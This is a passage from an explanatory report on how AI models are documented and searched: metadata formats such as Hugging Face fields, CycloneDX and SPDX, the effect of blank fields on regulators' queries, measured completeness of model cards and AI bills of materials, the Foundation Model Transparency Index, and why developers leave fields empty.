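- The execution package holds the model's predictions on particular inputs. Each prediction can link to a concept in a knowledge base, a store of general facts about the world.
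- The evaluation package holds test results together with the hardware that produced them.

Query 7 combines the task from the configuration package with the speed and memory figures from the evaluation package. For the execution package, Li and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to know whether a model relies on wheels to recognise a car. For the housing classifier, this package could hold an entry for each test email with its score and a link to a concept such as "heating" or "damp". An auditor could then search for every missed email about heating, which the overall miss rate would not show.

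Their tool collects metadata in three ways. A person can fill in a form. The tool can also copy information from other collections, such as Hugging Face, and record where each entry came from. Or it can run the model on a dataset, on specified hardware, and measure the performance. An auditor should trust the measurements more, because they don't depend on the developer's honesty, while forms and copied entries only record what somebody claimed. But measurement requires access to the model and takes computing time, and it cannot recover facts about the past, such as who crowdsourced the training data.

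The prototype could copy records from other collections and run queries on them. Li and colleagues did not test how many of the seven queries it answered correctly, so their paper is best read as a design. Its schema only partly handles queries 5 and 6. It has a place to record the error rates, but someone still has to run the tests by gender and choose the prompts.

### Following links between records

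*MRM3* (Čop, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) presents a small working example of the fourth level, a knowledge graph covering 22 models that estimate a device's position from wireless signals. A knowledge graph is a database of things (nodes) and the links between them (relations), and this one has 113 nodes and 199 relations. Each model links to one of four training datasets, to its architecture and to the service it provides. Separate nodes for training and use link to the device that did the computing. A schema fixes the fields and their units, and a validation tool checks each file before it goes into the graph.

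A sample query lists the models by the energy they use per answer. A random forest (a model made of many decision trees) is at the top with 0.072 joules, and the model in fifth place uses 0.370. The query takes about three milliseconds, but with only 22 models, a person could have found the answer by reading the records. The energy figures are comparable only because every model ran on the same device, which would not be true of records from thousands of developers.

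The choice of fields also limits the graph. Čop and colleagues left out licences because software can choose an efficient model without them, and the relations they describe do not include one from a model to its base model. A network operator choosing a model for a small device would not miss either, but a regulator tracing a fault needs the second. With a relation named BASED_ON, the regulator's search would take two lines in Cypher, the query language that they used:

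```
MATCH (m:Model)-[:BASED_ON*]->(b:Model {name: "small-english-lm"})
RETURN m.name
```

The asterisk makes the database follow the link any number of times, so the results include models derived from small-english-lm through other models. Hugging Face already creates such links from its base model field and shows them as a tree. Pal and colleagues warn that the tree is only as accurate as developers' entries in that field, and that older models often have no entry.

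### The formats in use

Hugging Face keeps its metadata in a block at the top of the model card's file. The block for the housing classifier might be:

```
license: apache-2.0
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-lab/small-english-lm
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- triage-company/housing-mail
```

Visitors can filter models by task (the `pipeline_tag`), licence, dataset and base model. The base model field accepts a list, so a merged model can list all its parents. If the developer doesn't specify how the model relates to its base model, the site infers it. Developers enter a licence that is not on the site's list as "other", with its name and a link. Filtering by "other" therefore returns models whose licences allow commercial use along with models whose licences forbid it.

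Test scores go into separate files. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires these files to include the benchmark, the task and the score. The benchmark's version, the date, the source and notes on the set-up are optional. Hugging Face's guide to the data shows how programs can download the scores of many models as one table or request all the scores of one model.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a program and their licences. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can use these inventories to look up which of its products contain that component. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to the models, datasets and licences in an AI product.

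CycloneDX puts a whole model card inside the inventory. Its fields derive from the schema of TensorFlow's Model Card Toolkit, according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for the format. This simplified entry for the housing classifier follows the example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*:

```
name: housing-triage
version: 1
pedigree:
  ancestors:
    - name: small-english-lm
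      version: 1.3
modelCard:
  datasets: housing-mail
  performanceMetrics:
    - type: urgent emails missed
      value: 60%
      slice: aged 65 or over, second language
      confidenceInterval: 39% to 78%
```

The `slice` field identifies the group a result applies to, so this format can hold the subgroup results that Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

SPDX stores many facts as relationships between entries. SPDX's *AI* requires two licence relationships for every AI package. The declared licence is the one the developer states, and the concluded licence is the one that whoever wrote the record believes applies. If the housing company declares Apache 2.0 but an auditor concludes that the base model's licence forbids commercial use, software can find the conflict by comparing the two. Records can give much less detail about test results. A minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group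 lists an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.4669192 for a sentiment classifier, without naming the test dataset or group. Some fields also hold plain prose. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* documents an early version of the format that puts all of a model's limitations into one optional piece of text.

SPDX is moving further towards graphs. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents the next version as a knowledge graph for entire supply chains, with 76 types of relationship instead of 59. Version 3.1 is a release candidate, and SPDX warns that some features may change or be removed before the final release. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft standard based on SPDX 3.0, with conformance rules for AI and datasets.

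Croissant is a format for describing a dataset's files and the fields inside them. With it, a program could identify that each housing record contains an email, the tenant's age and the staff's mark before loading any records. Čop and colleagues note that Hugging Face has adopted Croissant, and consider structured formats for models less developed. A model's record can link to a dataset that has a Croissant description, much as Li and colleagues' configuration package links to their dataset package.

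The same facts about the housing classifier fare differently in Hugging Face's fields and in CycloneDX:

| Fact | Hugging Face's fields | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Built on small-english-lm 1.3 | Name kept, version lost | Both kept |
| By fine-tuning | Kept | Only in a description or a linked file |
| Trained on private emails | Name kept; a link only if the site hosts the dataset | A separate entry with name, version and classification |
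| Misses 60% of urgent emails from older second-language writers | No place, because the test is not a benchmark on the site | Kept, with the group and the confidence interval |
| 12 misses out of 20 | Lost | Lost, though the wide interval hints at a small sample |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Only in prose | Only in prose |
| Staff should read every email | Only in prose | In a field for use cases, as a free sentence |

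Even a correct conversion of the company's CycloneDX entry into Hugging Face's fields loses the base model's version and the 60% figure, and converting back can't restore them. An auditor should therefore ask for the record in its original format. Software can find the use cases field, shown in the last row, in every CycloneDX entry, but it can't sort the models by how much human review they need, because each developer words the field differently.

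### A worked query, and what blanks do to it

Suppose a regulator has records for five models, all tested on the same set of urgent messages. One of the base models, plain-lm, has no parent.

| Model | Base model | Training datasets | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| housing-triage | small-english-lm | housing-mail | 11% |
| clinic-sorter | small-english-lm | clinic-mail, forum-posts | 6% |
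| repairs-router | housing-triage | (blank) | 14% |
| benefits-desk | plain-lm | forum-posts | 12% |
| school-inbox | (blank) | school-mail | (blank) |

The regulator wants the descendants of small-english-lm that miss more than 10% of urgent messages. The search takes three steps:

1. Find the models with small-english-lm in the base model field. These are housing-triage and clinic-sorter.
2. Look for models built on either of those. This adds repairs-router, and nothing is built on repairs-router, so the search for descendants ends.
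3. Keep the ones that miss more than 10%, which leaves housing-triage and repairs-router.

A filter on the base model field alone would have stopped after the first step and missed repairs-router, the worst performer in the table. Even the full search leaves out school-inbox, which may belong in the results, because two of its fields are blank.

Suppose the regulator learns that forum-posts, a dataset copied from a web forum, contains people's medical details. Two models, clinic-sorter and benefits-desk, have it in their records. Finding the models that did not use it is much harder, because different databases treat the blank in the repairs-router record differently, and they do so without warning. In SQL, the most common database language, comparing a blank with anything gives "unknown", and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so the condition "dataset is not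 forum-posts" leaves out repairs-router. In a graph database, the natural query is for models with no link to forum-posts. Since repairs-router has no link to any dataset, this query returns it as though its developer had declared that it did not use forum-posts.

There is a further difficulty, because models inherit from the data behind their base models. The developer of small-english-lm entered only "web data", which may include the forum. The answers to "Did forum posts go into this model?" therefore depend on how the regulator treats blanks and ancestors:

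| Model | Blank counts as "no" | Blank counts as "unknown" | Base models' data also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| housing-triage | No | No | Unknown |
| clinic-sorter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| repairs-router | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| benefits-desk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| school-inbox | No | No | Unknown |

In the last column, the regulator cannot clear any model, because a "no" requires complete lists of datasets for the model and all its ancestors. One correct mention of forum-posts is enough for a "yes".

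A format can reduce the confusion by using different values for different kinds of absence. SPDX (2024) uses NoneElement to assert that there is nothing to list and NoAssertionElement to make no claim. If the developer of repairs-router had entered NoneElement for its training datasets, the regulator could have held the company to that statement. NoAssertionElement applies whether the record's author tried to find out and failed, did not try, or chose not to say, so it is less precise than separate entries for "unknown" and "withheld, available to auditors". In Hugging Face's block, a missing `datasets` line could mean any of these things.

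Blank fields do more damage in a large collection. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 models used a dataset D, and that developers filled in 39% of the dataset fields. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found about that share filled in among AIBOMs they generated from Hugging Face pages. Suppose also that every entry is correct and that developers who used D were as likely as others to fill in the field.

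| | Used D | Did not use D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field filled in | 390 | 3,510 | 3,900 |
| Field blank | 610 | 5,490 | 6,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A search for models that used D finds 390 of the 1,000 that did. If blanks count as "no", a search for models that did not use D returns 9,610, including 610 that did. An accurate answer would list 390 models as having used D, 3,510 as not having used it, and 6,100 as unknown.

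The records show only that between 390 and 6,490 models used D. Dividing 390 by 0.39 gives the correct total of 1,000, but only because models that used D were as likely as the others to have the field filled in. Developers who used a dubious dataset have a reason to leave the field empty. If the field were filled in for only 20% of the models that used D, while the overall share stayed at 39%, the search would find 200 models and the same division would give 513. Even with a correct estimate, the regulator would not know which models to investigate.

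### Searching without complete records

When a field is blank, the model itself may still hold evidence. Pal and colleagues use the term "model lake" for a large collection of varied models and related data, many of them poorly documented. They distinguish three views of a model. The history view covers its training data and training procedure, the intrinsic view covers its architecture and weights, and the extrinsic view covers its behaviour, or the outputs it gives for particular inputs.

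Each view supports different searches and requires different access. "Find all models trained on this corpus of US Supreme Court cases" is about history and is easy to answer if developers recorded it. "Find models that outperform Model X on Benchmark Y" is about behaviour, and anyone who can run the models can answer it. Researchers who have the weights can look for models with similar internals, and can sometimes find a parent model missing from the record. For a hosted model, outsiders can usually study only its behaviour, which is the extrinsic view.

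The regulator looking for the fault in small-english-lm could test each candidate model directly by sending it 200 short messages such as "no heating, baby ill" and counting how many it treats as routine. This would find faulty models even if their base model fields were blank. It would not show where the fault came from, since an unrelated model can make the same mistake, and testing every model in a large collection would be expensive. Records are useful for narrowing the list first, as long as the regulator also tests some models whose records are blank.

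Tables inside model cards are another source of searchable information, because developers often put their results there even when they leave the metadata fields empty. Dong, Zhong and Miller (2025), in *ModelTables*, collected more than 90,000 tables about more than 60,000 models. They started with over 1.1 million Hugging Face cards, of which about 68% had any content, and roughly 17% of those contained a table that software could extract. Because only about one card in nine had such a table, they added tables from linked code repositories and research papers. The tables differ in layout and units. Some list benchmarks in columns and others in rows, and training length may appear as "3 epochs" in one table and "1500 steps" in another.

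Dong and colleagues tested search over this material by using one table as the query and checking whether the first result was related to it. Two tables counted as related if their models shared a dataset or a lineage, or if their papers were connected by citations. The best method in their summary compares numerical representations of the tables' content, and its first result was related to the query 66.5% of the time. For a method that looks for tables with matching columns, the figure was 54.8%, and only 31.3% when lineage was the only relation that counted. Such searches can give an auditor leads, but they are far too unreliable to list every descendant of a faulty model.

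Dong and Miller (2026), in *Diversed Model Discovery via Structured Table Discovery*, used the same collection to help people compare models. Searching by the meaning of the text tends to return many models from one family, because developers reuse their descriptions. Their method finds the card that best matches the user's request, takes the tables associated with it, and looks for other tables that share words with them, have the same names in a column, or have columns of the same kind. It then returns the cards those tables belong to. On 597 requests, this produced a wider range of relevant evidence than text search did.

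In *ModelLakeFishing*, Liu, Dong and Miller (2026) applied graph methods to 3,016,439 models. They had only 247,803 recorded results, fewer than one for every 12 models, so they trained a system to infer promising candidates from these results, similarities between datasets, and lineage. Given a dataset and a task, the system included the best model on record in its top ten for 29.68% of the test queries. Scoring every model in the collection, instead of using a fast index to pick candidates, would have raised this only to about 32%, so performance is limited mostly by the evidence and what the system can learn from it.

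Ten good suggestions may be enough for someone choosing a model, but a regulator tracing a fault needs to find every affected model. The regulator cannot tell from a ranked shortlist how many models it has left out.

### Whether language models make schemas unnecessary

Developers may not need to fill in fields at all, because a language model can read a card and answer questions about it. If three million cards average 2,000 tokens each, reading all six billion tokens costs $600 at ten cents per million. Free text can also hold facts that nobody thought to create a field for. If a developer wrote that a model "sometimes ignores negation", a language model could connect this with the fault in small-english-lm, while a schema designed two years earlier would have no field for it. Some tools already work this way. HuggingGPT, which Pal and colleagues discuss, uses a language model to read the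 descriptions of other models and choose among them for each task.

Pal and colleagues add that HuggingGPT depends on the quality of those descriptions, which better reading can't fix. Nearly a third of the cards that Dong and colleagues started with were empty. If a language model is asked about the training data of a model with an empty card, it may give a plausible guess. Entering that guess in the record without labelling it as a guess is worse than leaving a blank, because the regulator can no longer see that the fact is missing.

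When a fact is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the results wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the three million models used dataset D, and every one of their cards mentions it. A language model finds 99% of them, or 990. It also wrongly reports D for one in a thousand of the other models, perhaps because the developer used D only for testing or mentioned it in a comparison. That adds 2,999 false results, so three-quarters of the list is wrong. If the language model saves the sentence it based each result on, a person or a second model can correct the list by checking about 4,000 sentences instead of three million cards.

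Counting, sorting or combining these answers also requires storing them in a consistent form, which amounts to a schema. When Dong and Miller evaluated their search method, they had a language model read each card and fill in six fixed fields: model, base model, variant, dataset, metric and value. It left a field empty if the card lacked that information. For example, from the card for a compressed version of the model Kimi K2, it extracted the base model and a score of 0.537 on a coding benchmark as separate entries. Li and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that software could extract facts from card text into their schema, and current language models make that practical.

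Training software should record the details it can capture exactly, such as the hash, the settings and the base model's version, and language models should draft the remaining fields from the developer's prose. Each drafted entry should carry a label and a link to its source sentence, and the developer should confirm it. The original text is also worth keeping, because when a new fault is discovered, a regulator can have a language model reread the text and add a field for that fault.

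## How complete model records are

A search of model records can return only what developers entered. The regulator tracing the fault in small-english-lm therefore needs to know how complete the records are, meaning what share of the expected fields have substantive content. Researchers have estimated this by counting the models that have a card, reading samples of cards, and analyzing tens of thousands of pages with software. Their figures for test metrics alone range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

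### Hugging Face in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an early large count, found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted on 1 October 2022, or 42.8%. (The paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which does not match its own counts.) Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so someone who picked a popular model would usually have found a card. This is less reassuring for a regulator, because a model with few downloads can still affect many people. The housing office, for example, downloads its classifier once and then runs it on thousands of emails a month.

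Liang and colleagues then used software to look for keywords typical of each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the most downloaded models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. Of the more than 32,000 cards, 639 (2.0%) had a section on environmental impact. In 542 of those, the section appears to be standard text from an automatic model-building tool. Developers may have written the section themselves in the other 97.

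A section can also lack the facts a reader would expect. When Liang and colleagues grouped sentences by topic, they found a description of the training data in 32.7% of the training sections, or about 24% of all cards and 10% of all models. They found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of cards. The true share with test results is probably higher, because the method worked on sentences and developers often put results in tables. The reported results tended to cover the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

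Human readers can also notice when a heading has nothing under it. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected the model cards on the site in July 2022 and found that 39.62% of its 55,280 models had a card with any content. Two of them then read a random sample of 378 cards, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. An intended use heading appeared in 52.4% of the sample but was empty in 31% of the sample, so only about 21% of the cards had any text under it. A training data heading appeared in 57.7% of the cards, but only about 28% had any text under it. One card in the sample (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

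Roughly one model in 12 had a card with any text under an intended use heading. A program that checked only for the heading would have counted one in five.

### Card coverage in 2025

Cards have since become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. But the site had grown so fast that the number of models without a card rose from about 43,000 in the 2022 count to about 613,000.

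The median card had 238 words, which would average about 26 for each of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. That is about enough for the housing company to name its test set but not to explain who is missing from it. A few enormous cards, the longest with about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436 words. The shortest card had 11 characters and still counts towards the 67%. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards tend to get shorter and more standardised from base models to their descendants.

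*AI Transparency Atlas* reports much better coverage in a smaller sample. Its researchers rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics. Over 90% of the cards mentioned the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics, about 65% mentioned safety tests, and about 60% mentioned bias or uses that the developer ruled out. These figures are poor evidence that documentation has improved since 2022. The researchers picked cards to cover varied types and sizes of model, so the sample may not represent the site. They also counted a topic as present even if the card mentioned it only superficially.

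They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licence information. A program that looks for "Intended use" could therefore miss a section called "What this model is for" and wrongly count the card as incomplete.

### What a score of 54 out of 100 means

In the largest recent measurement, Erfan and colleagues started with 2.9 million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each through the AIBOM Generator, a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The tool extracts information from a model's page and files, writes an AI bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, and scores its completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31.

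The score adds up points in five categories, and the published averages are enough to rebuild it:

| Category | Examples of fields | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Format name, serial number of the file | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | Purpose, supplier, domain | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts | Name, version, description, licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
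| Model card | Datasets, limitations, intended use | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | Links to paper, code, download page | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool then takes 5% off the score of any record that lacks five or more fields marked as important, and 10% or 20% off the score of any record that lacks several critical fields. Taking 5% off 57.0 gives 54.2, very close to the published mean, which suggests that nearly every record lost the 5%.

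The mean is less impressive given that the lowest score in the study was 46.6. A record with the lowest observed share in every category would get 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the penalty. Such a record has no licence, and its only links lead back to the model's own page. It still gets 20 points for required fields because the generator can fill them in without any information about the model. These fields are the format's name and version and the file's serial number and version.

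Erfan and colleagues call the records moderately complete. But the average record is less than eight points above one with almost no documentation, and the best 269 records reach only 68.7. The individual fields are more informative than the total:

| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
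| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 models) |
| Intended use | 0% |

Answering a precise question usually requires several of these fields. Suppose the regulator wants to find models under a given licence, trained on a given dataset, with a known limitation. In the study's breakdown by licence, dataset and paper, 8,137 records (8.3%) have entries for all three. If the regulator looks for a safety risk assessment instead of a limitation, the share falls to 5.8%.

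Records missing one field also tend to be missing others. Technical limitations appear in 37% of records that have a licence, a dataset and a link to a paper, but in fewer than 3% of the 18,667 records that have none of those three. A regulator who finds one important field blank therefore can't expect the others to be filled in.

These figures probably overstate how complete records are across Hugging Face as a whole. The study left out about 97% of the site's models because they had 100 downloads or fewer, and in 2022 the most downloaded models had the most complete cards. The study also covers mostly text generators, which make up 84% of its records.

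### Why intended use came out at zero

The zero for intended use is unlikely to reflect what developers wrote. If only 1% of cards had usable text on intended use, about 980 records should have had an entry, and about 21% of cards in the hand-read sample from 2022 had text on it. Six other model card fields also have zero entries, including test metrics, ethical considerations and information about training. Yet the same tool found hyperparameters, which are information about training, in 24,884 records.

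The most likely explanation is that the generator has no working rule for copying text from model cards into these fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the extraction may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 records by hand, but they compared their data with the generator's own score reports, which would not reveal text the generator had missed. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists field checks, completeness scoring and automated extraction among the things the project is improving.

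This is still an inference, but someone could test it by taking 100 cards that clearly state an intended use, running them through the generator and counting the blanks. If all 100 come out blank, the fault is in the tool.

A query on intended use returns nothing from these AIBOMs, regardless of what the cards contain, so the zero is accurate for anyone searching them but doesn't measure developers' effort. The 39.35% for datasets may also understate that effort, because a developer may have described the training data in prose that the generator did not pick up.

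### Filled fields with little in them

Counting an entry as complete because it isn't blank can overstate how complete the records are. In the AIBOM study, 99.99% of the 97,940 records had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one with more than placeholder content.

Dataset entries can be just as uninformative. According to Laufer and colleagues, the dataset that appears most often in Hugging Face's metadata is "imagefolder". Hugging Face's software uses this generic name for any local folder of images. A search for it returns many models with nothing in common except that their developers loaded images from a folder.

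Limitations sections on popular models' cards often contain general warnings that a deployer can't act on. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production, in about 89% of the limitations sections on the top 100 cards.

A better measure would rate the content of each entry. *AI Transparency Atlas* graded items as detailed, mentioned or absent. On that scale, "customer emails" in the housing classifier's dataset field would count only as mentioned. Such grading takes judgement, so the researchers automated it for a second group of 50 models. For each item in their scheme, software searched for public documents, three language models graded what it found, and the majority grade was used. The whole process cost less than $3.

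The largest gaps were in safety. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on tests for deceptive behaviour, which are worth four points per model in the Atlas scheme. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. The Atlas reports no comparison between grades assigned by language models and grades assigned by humans, and a failed search would look the same as a missing disclosure.

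### What frontier developers publish

Large developers have staff to write documentation, and their models reach far more people than most models on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

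The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven. They compiled reports on six more companies themselves, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average during that phase.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14. Without IBM, the average would be 36.

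| Area | Average share of indicators met | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies met no indicator |
| Usage data | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used for the final training run |
| Risks | 32% | Four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |
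| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results; two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
| Release | 69% | All published a change log; at least six had no public rules for numbering versions |
| Acceptable use | 69% | All stated which uses they permit and prohibit |

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern on Hugging Face, where developers filled in the training section most often and gave little attention to limits on use. A regulator could look up what each of the 13 companies forbids its customers to do, but for most of them could not find out what languages or subjects the training data covered. Only seven companies disclosed which other models theirs depended on, so a search for descendants of a faulty model would have gaps here too.

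Documentation of training data had not improved much by August 2026, at least among models with downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, calls for.

The Index measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep good records internally. A company can also earn a point without disclosing the information itself. If it trained its model on someone else's computers and could not get the energy figures, Wan and colleagues gave it the point for admitting this and naming the party that had them. This rule is sensible because a regulator then knows whom to ask, but even a perfect score could leave some information missing.

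The scores also depend on the effort put into gathering information. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Companies that take part may simply be more open, but the researchers may also have missed some of what the other six had published. For those six, the AI agent found more information than the human searchers on an average of 13 indicators and less on eight. The researchers combined the two sets of findings, which should have reduced the omissions, but nobody knows how much both searches missed.

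### Why the drop from 2024 is hard to interpret

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The scores from the two years are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

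The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index, and they averaged 21.5 in 2025. The nine that were also in the 2024 edition averaged 49, so the newcomers lowered the overall average by more than eight points.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its 37-point drop reflects both a harder test and a different way of gathering evidence. Refusing to take part reduces transparency, since companies had used the 2024 reports to publish facts for the first time, but it is different from withdrawing a fact already disclosed.

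Some direct evidence of decline comes from AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Comparing the nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer test of the overall trend, though it would leave out most of what the Index covers.

### The system cards of 2025 and 2026

xAI's score of 14 on the Index is hard to square with *AI Transparency Atlas*, which puts the company's documentation at about 80% complete. Part of the explanation is timing. The Index scored Grok 3, from early 2025, while the Atlas reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, published that November. They also reward different things. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and severe risks, and the Index gives 34 of its 100 to data, computing and other resources. A company that publishes many safety results and almost nothing about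 its data can do well on the first and badly on the second. Anthropic also did much better on the Atlas, with about 80% against 46 on the Index.

The Atlas's comparison of five developers' documents shows how much the choice of topics varies:

| Model | Prominent topics in its documentation |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks, knowledge with both civilian and military uses |
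| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, compressed versions, safeguards, fine-tuning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Tests by outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, deception |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from agents, cheating on tasks, research on the model's internals |

The documents of 2026 are no easier to compare. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected in September averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 130 times the length of the median Hugging Face card. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Some cards focused on capability benchmarks, and others on safety or the decision to release the model. The number of quantitative tests reported ranged from a handful to dozens. Developers often used their own tests. Campsie and colleagues accept that this can be justified, because older tests may no longer capture the risks that matter, but it means that two long documents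 have few results in common.

They also describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any extensive card, although the Atlas had given xAI its high mark months earlier. Judgments of how extensive a card is evidently depend on what the reader is looking for.

Long system cards can still omit basic facts. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long cards, but in the 2025 Index they met none of the indicators on training data properties or computing. Such omissions are harder to notice in prose than in a set of fields. Software can immediately detect an empty dataset field in a CycloneDX entry, but someone checking a system card has to read all 30,000 words to confirm that the size of the training data is missing.

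## Why fields are left empty, and what gets them filled in

The housing company may have left its dataset field blank because nobody had time to fill it in, while the developer of small-english-lm may have done so on its lawyers' advice. A tool that drafts entries would help only the housing company. People who study or write model records have proposed six causes of blank fields, and each explains some cases much better than others.

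### The work falls on people who gain little from it

Liang and colleagues report that, in a 2022 experiment, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and came to almost 600 words. At that rate, writing cards for the roughly 613,000 models that lacked one in 2025 would take about 409,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. Developers would have to do this work, but most of the benefit goes to strangers such as deployers, auditors and tenants.

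Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) note in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that development teams often sacrifice documentation to concerns that seem more pressing, such as getting to market quickly. They also found at least four cards on Hugging Face that the site's staff had written on the developers' behalf. According to Hugging Face's research on its users, the sections on limitations and intended uses are the hardest to write, and they are also among those a deployer most needs.

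Forty minutes is very little compared with the time and money that go into training a large model, so lack of time can't be why Anthropic and OpenAI leave basic facts about training data out of their long system cards. It better explains why someone leaves fields empty when uploading a fine-tuned model they don't expect anyone else to use.

### Facts that nobody kept or measured

Data scientists often build models in computational notebooks, which mix code, results and notes. They run pieces of code out of order, then edit and rerun them, and the notebook may keep no history of earlier versions. When Bhat and colleagues gave eight data scientists an unfamiliar notebook and its model card, six struggled to find the code the card described. A developer who returns to her own notebook after a year may have similar trouble.

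Many facts are still recorded in a model's files, though. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) studied 48 popular Hugging Face models with long cards, and 46 of them had a configuration file, which holds technical settings. Software could copy these settings into a record.

Some blanks are harder to fill because the information was never produced. Of those 48 cards, 44 had no test results for combinations of groups, probably because in most cases nobody had run the test. If the housing company never found out its tenants' ages, it can't calculate a miss rate for older tenants.

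### Templates that do not fit the model

Toma and colleagues had a language model sort the text of the 48 cards into a template based on the one Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The subsection on decision thresholds was empty for 45 of them. The housing classifier needs a threshold, but a model that writes free text usually has none. The template also had no place for some of what developers had written, and in the median card about 10% of the text ended up in a catch-all section called "Additional Information".

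A poor fit doesn't excuse most of the other blanks. For example, 27 of the 48 cards gave no contact details, which any developer could provide.

### Competitors and lawsuits

Developers also withhold facts that they know. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, hardware or training data. The results of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index are consistent with the concern about competition. Nearly all the companies it assessed published test results, which can help sales, but most met none of the indicators on training data, where disclosure could help a rival build a model.

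IBM is the main counterexample, since it is a commercial developer and ranked first in the Index. But it sells largely to other businesses, some of which want assurances about training data, so it may gain more from disclosure than a company with a popular chatbot would.

The fear of lawsuits has some basis too. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as part of the training data. Several authors sued Meta that July and cited the paper in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2 less than two weeks later, it described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. Given the short gap, the suit may not have caused the change, but other companies could see that naming a dataset had led to a lawsuit.

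Leaving a field empty only partly protects a company, because a court can order it to reveal its data once a case is under way. Legal risk also doesn't explain why developers who fine-tuned a model on a well-known public dataset so often fail to name it.

### Platforms that accept an empty card

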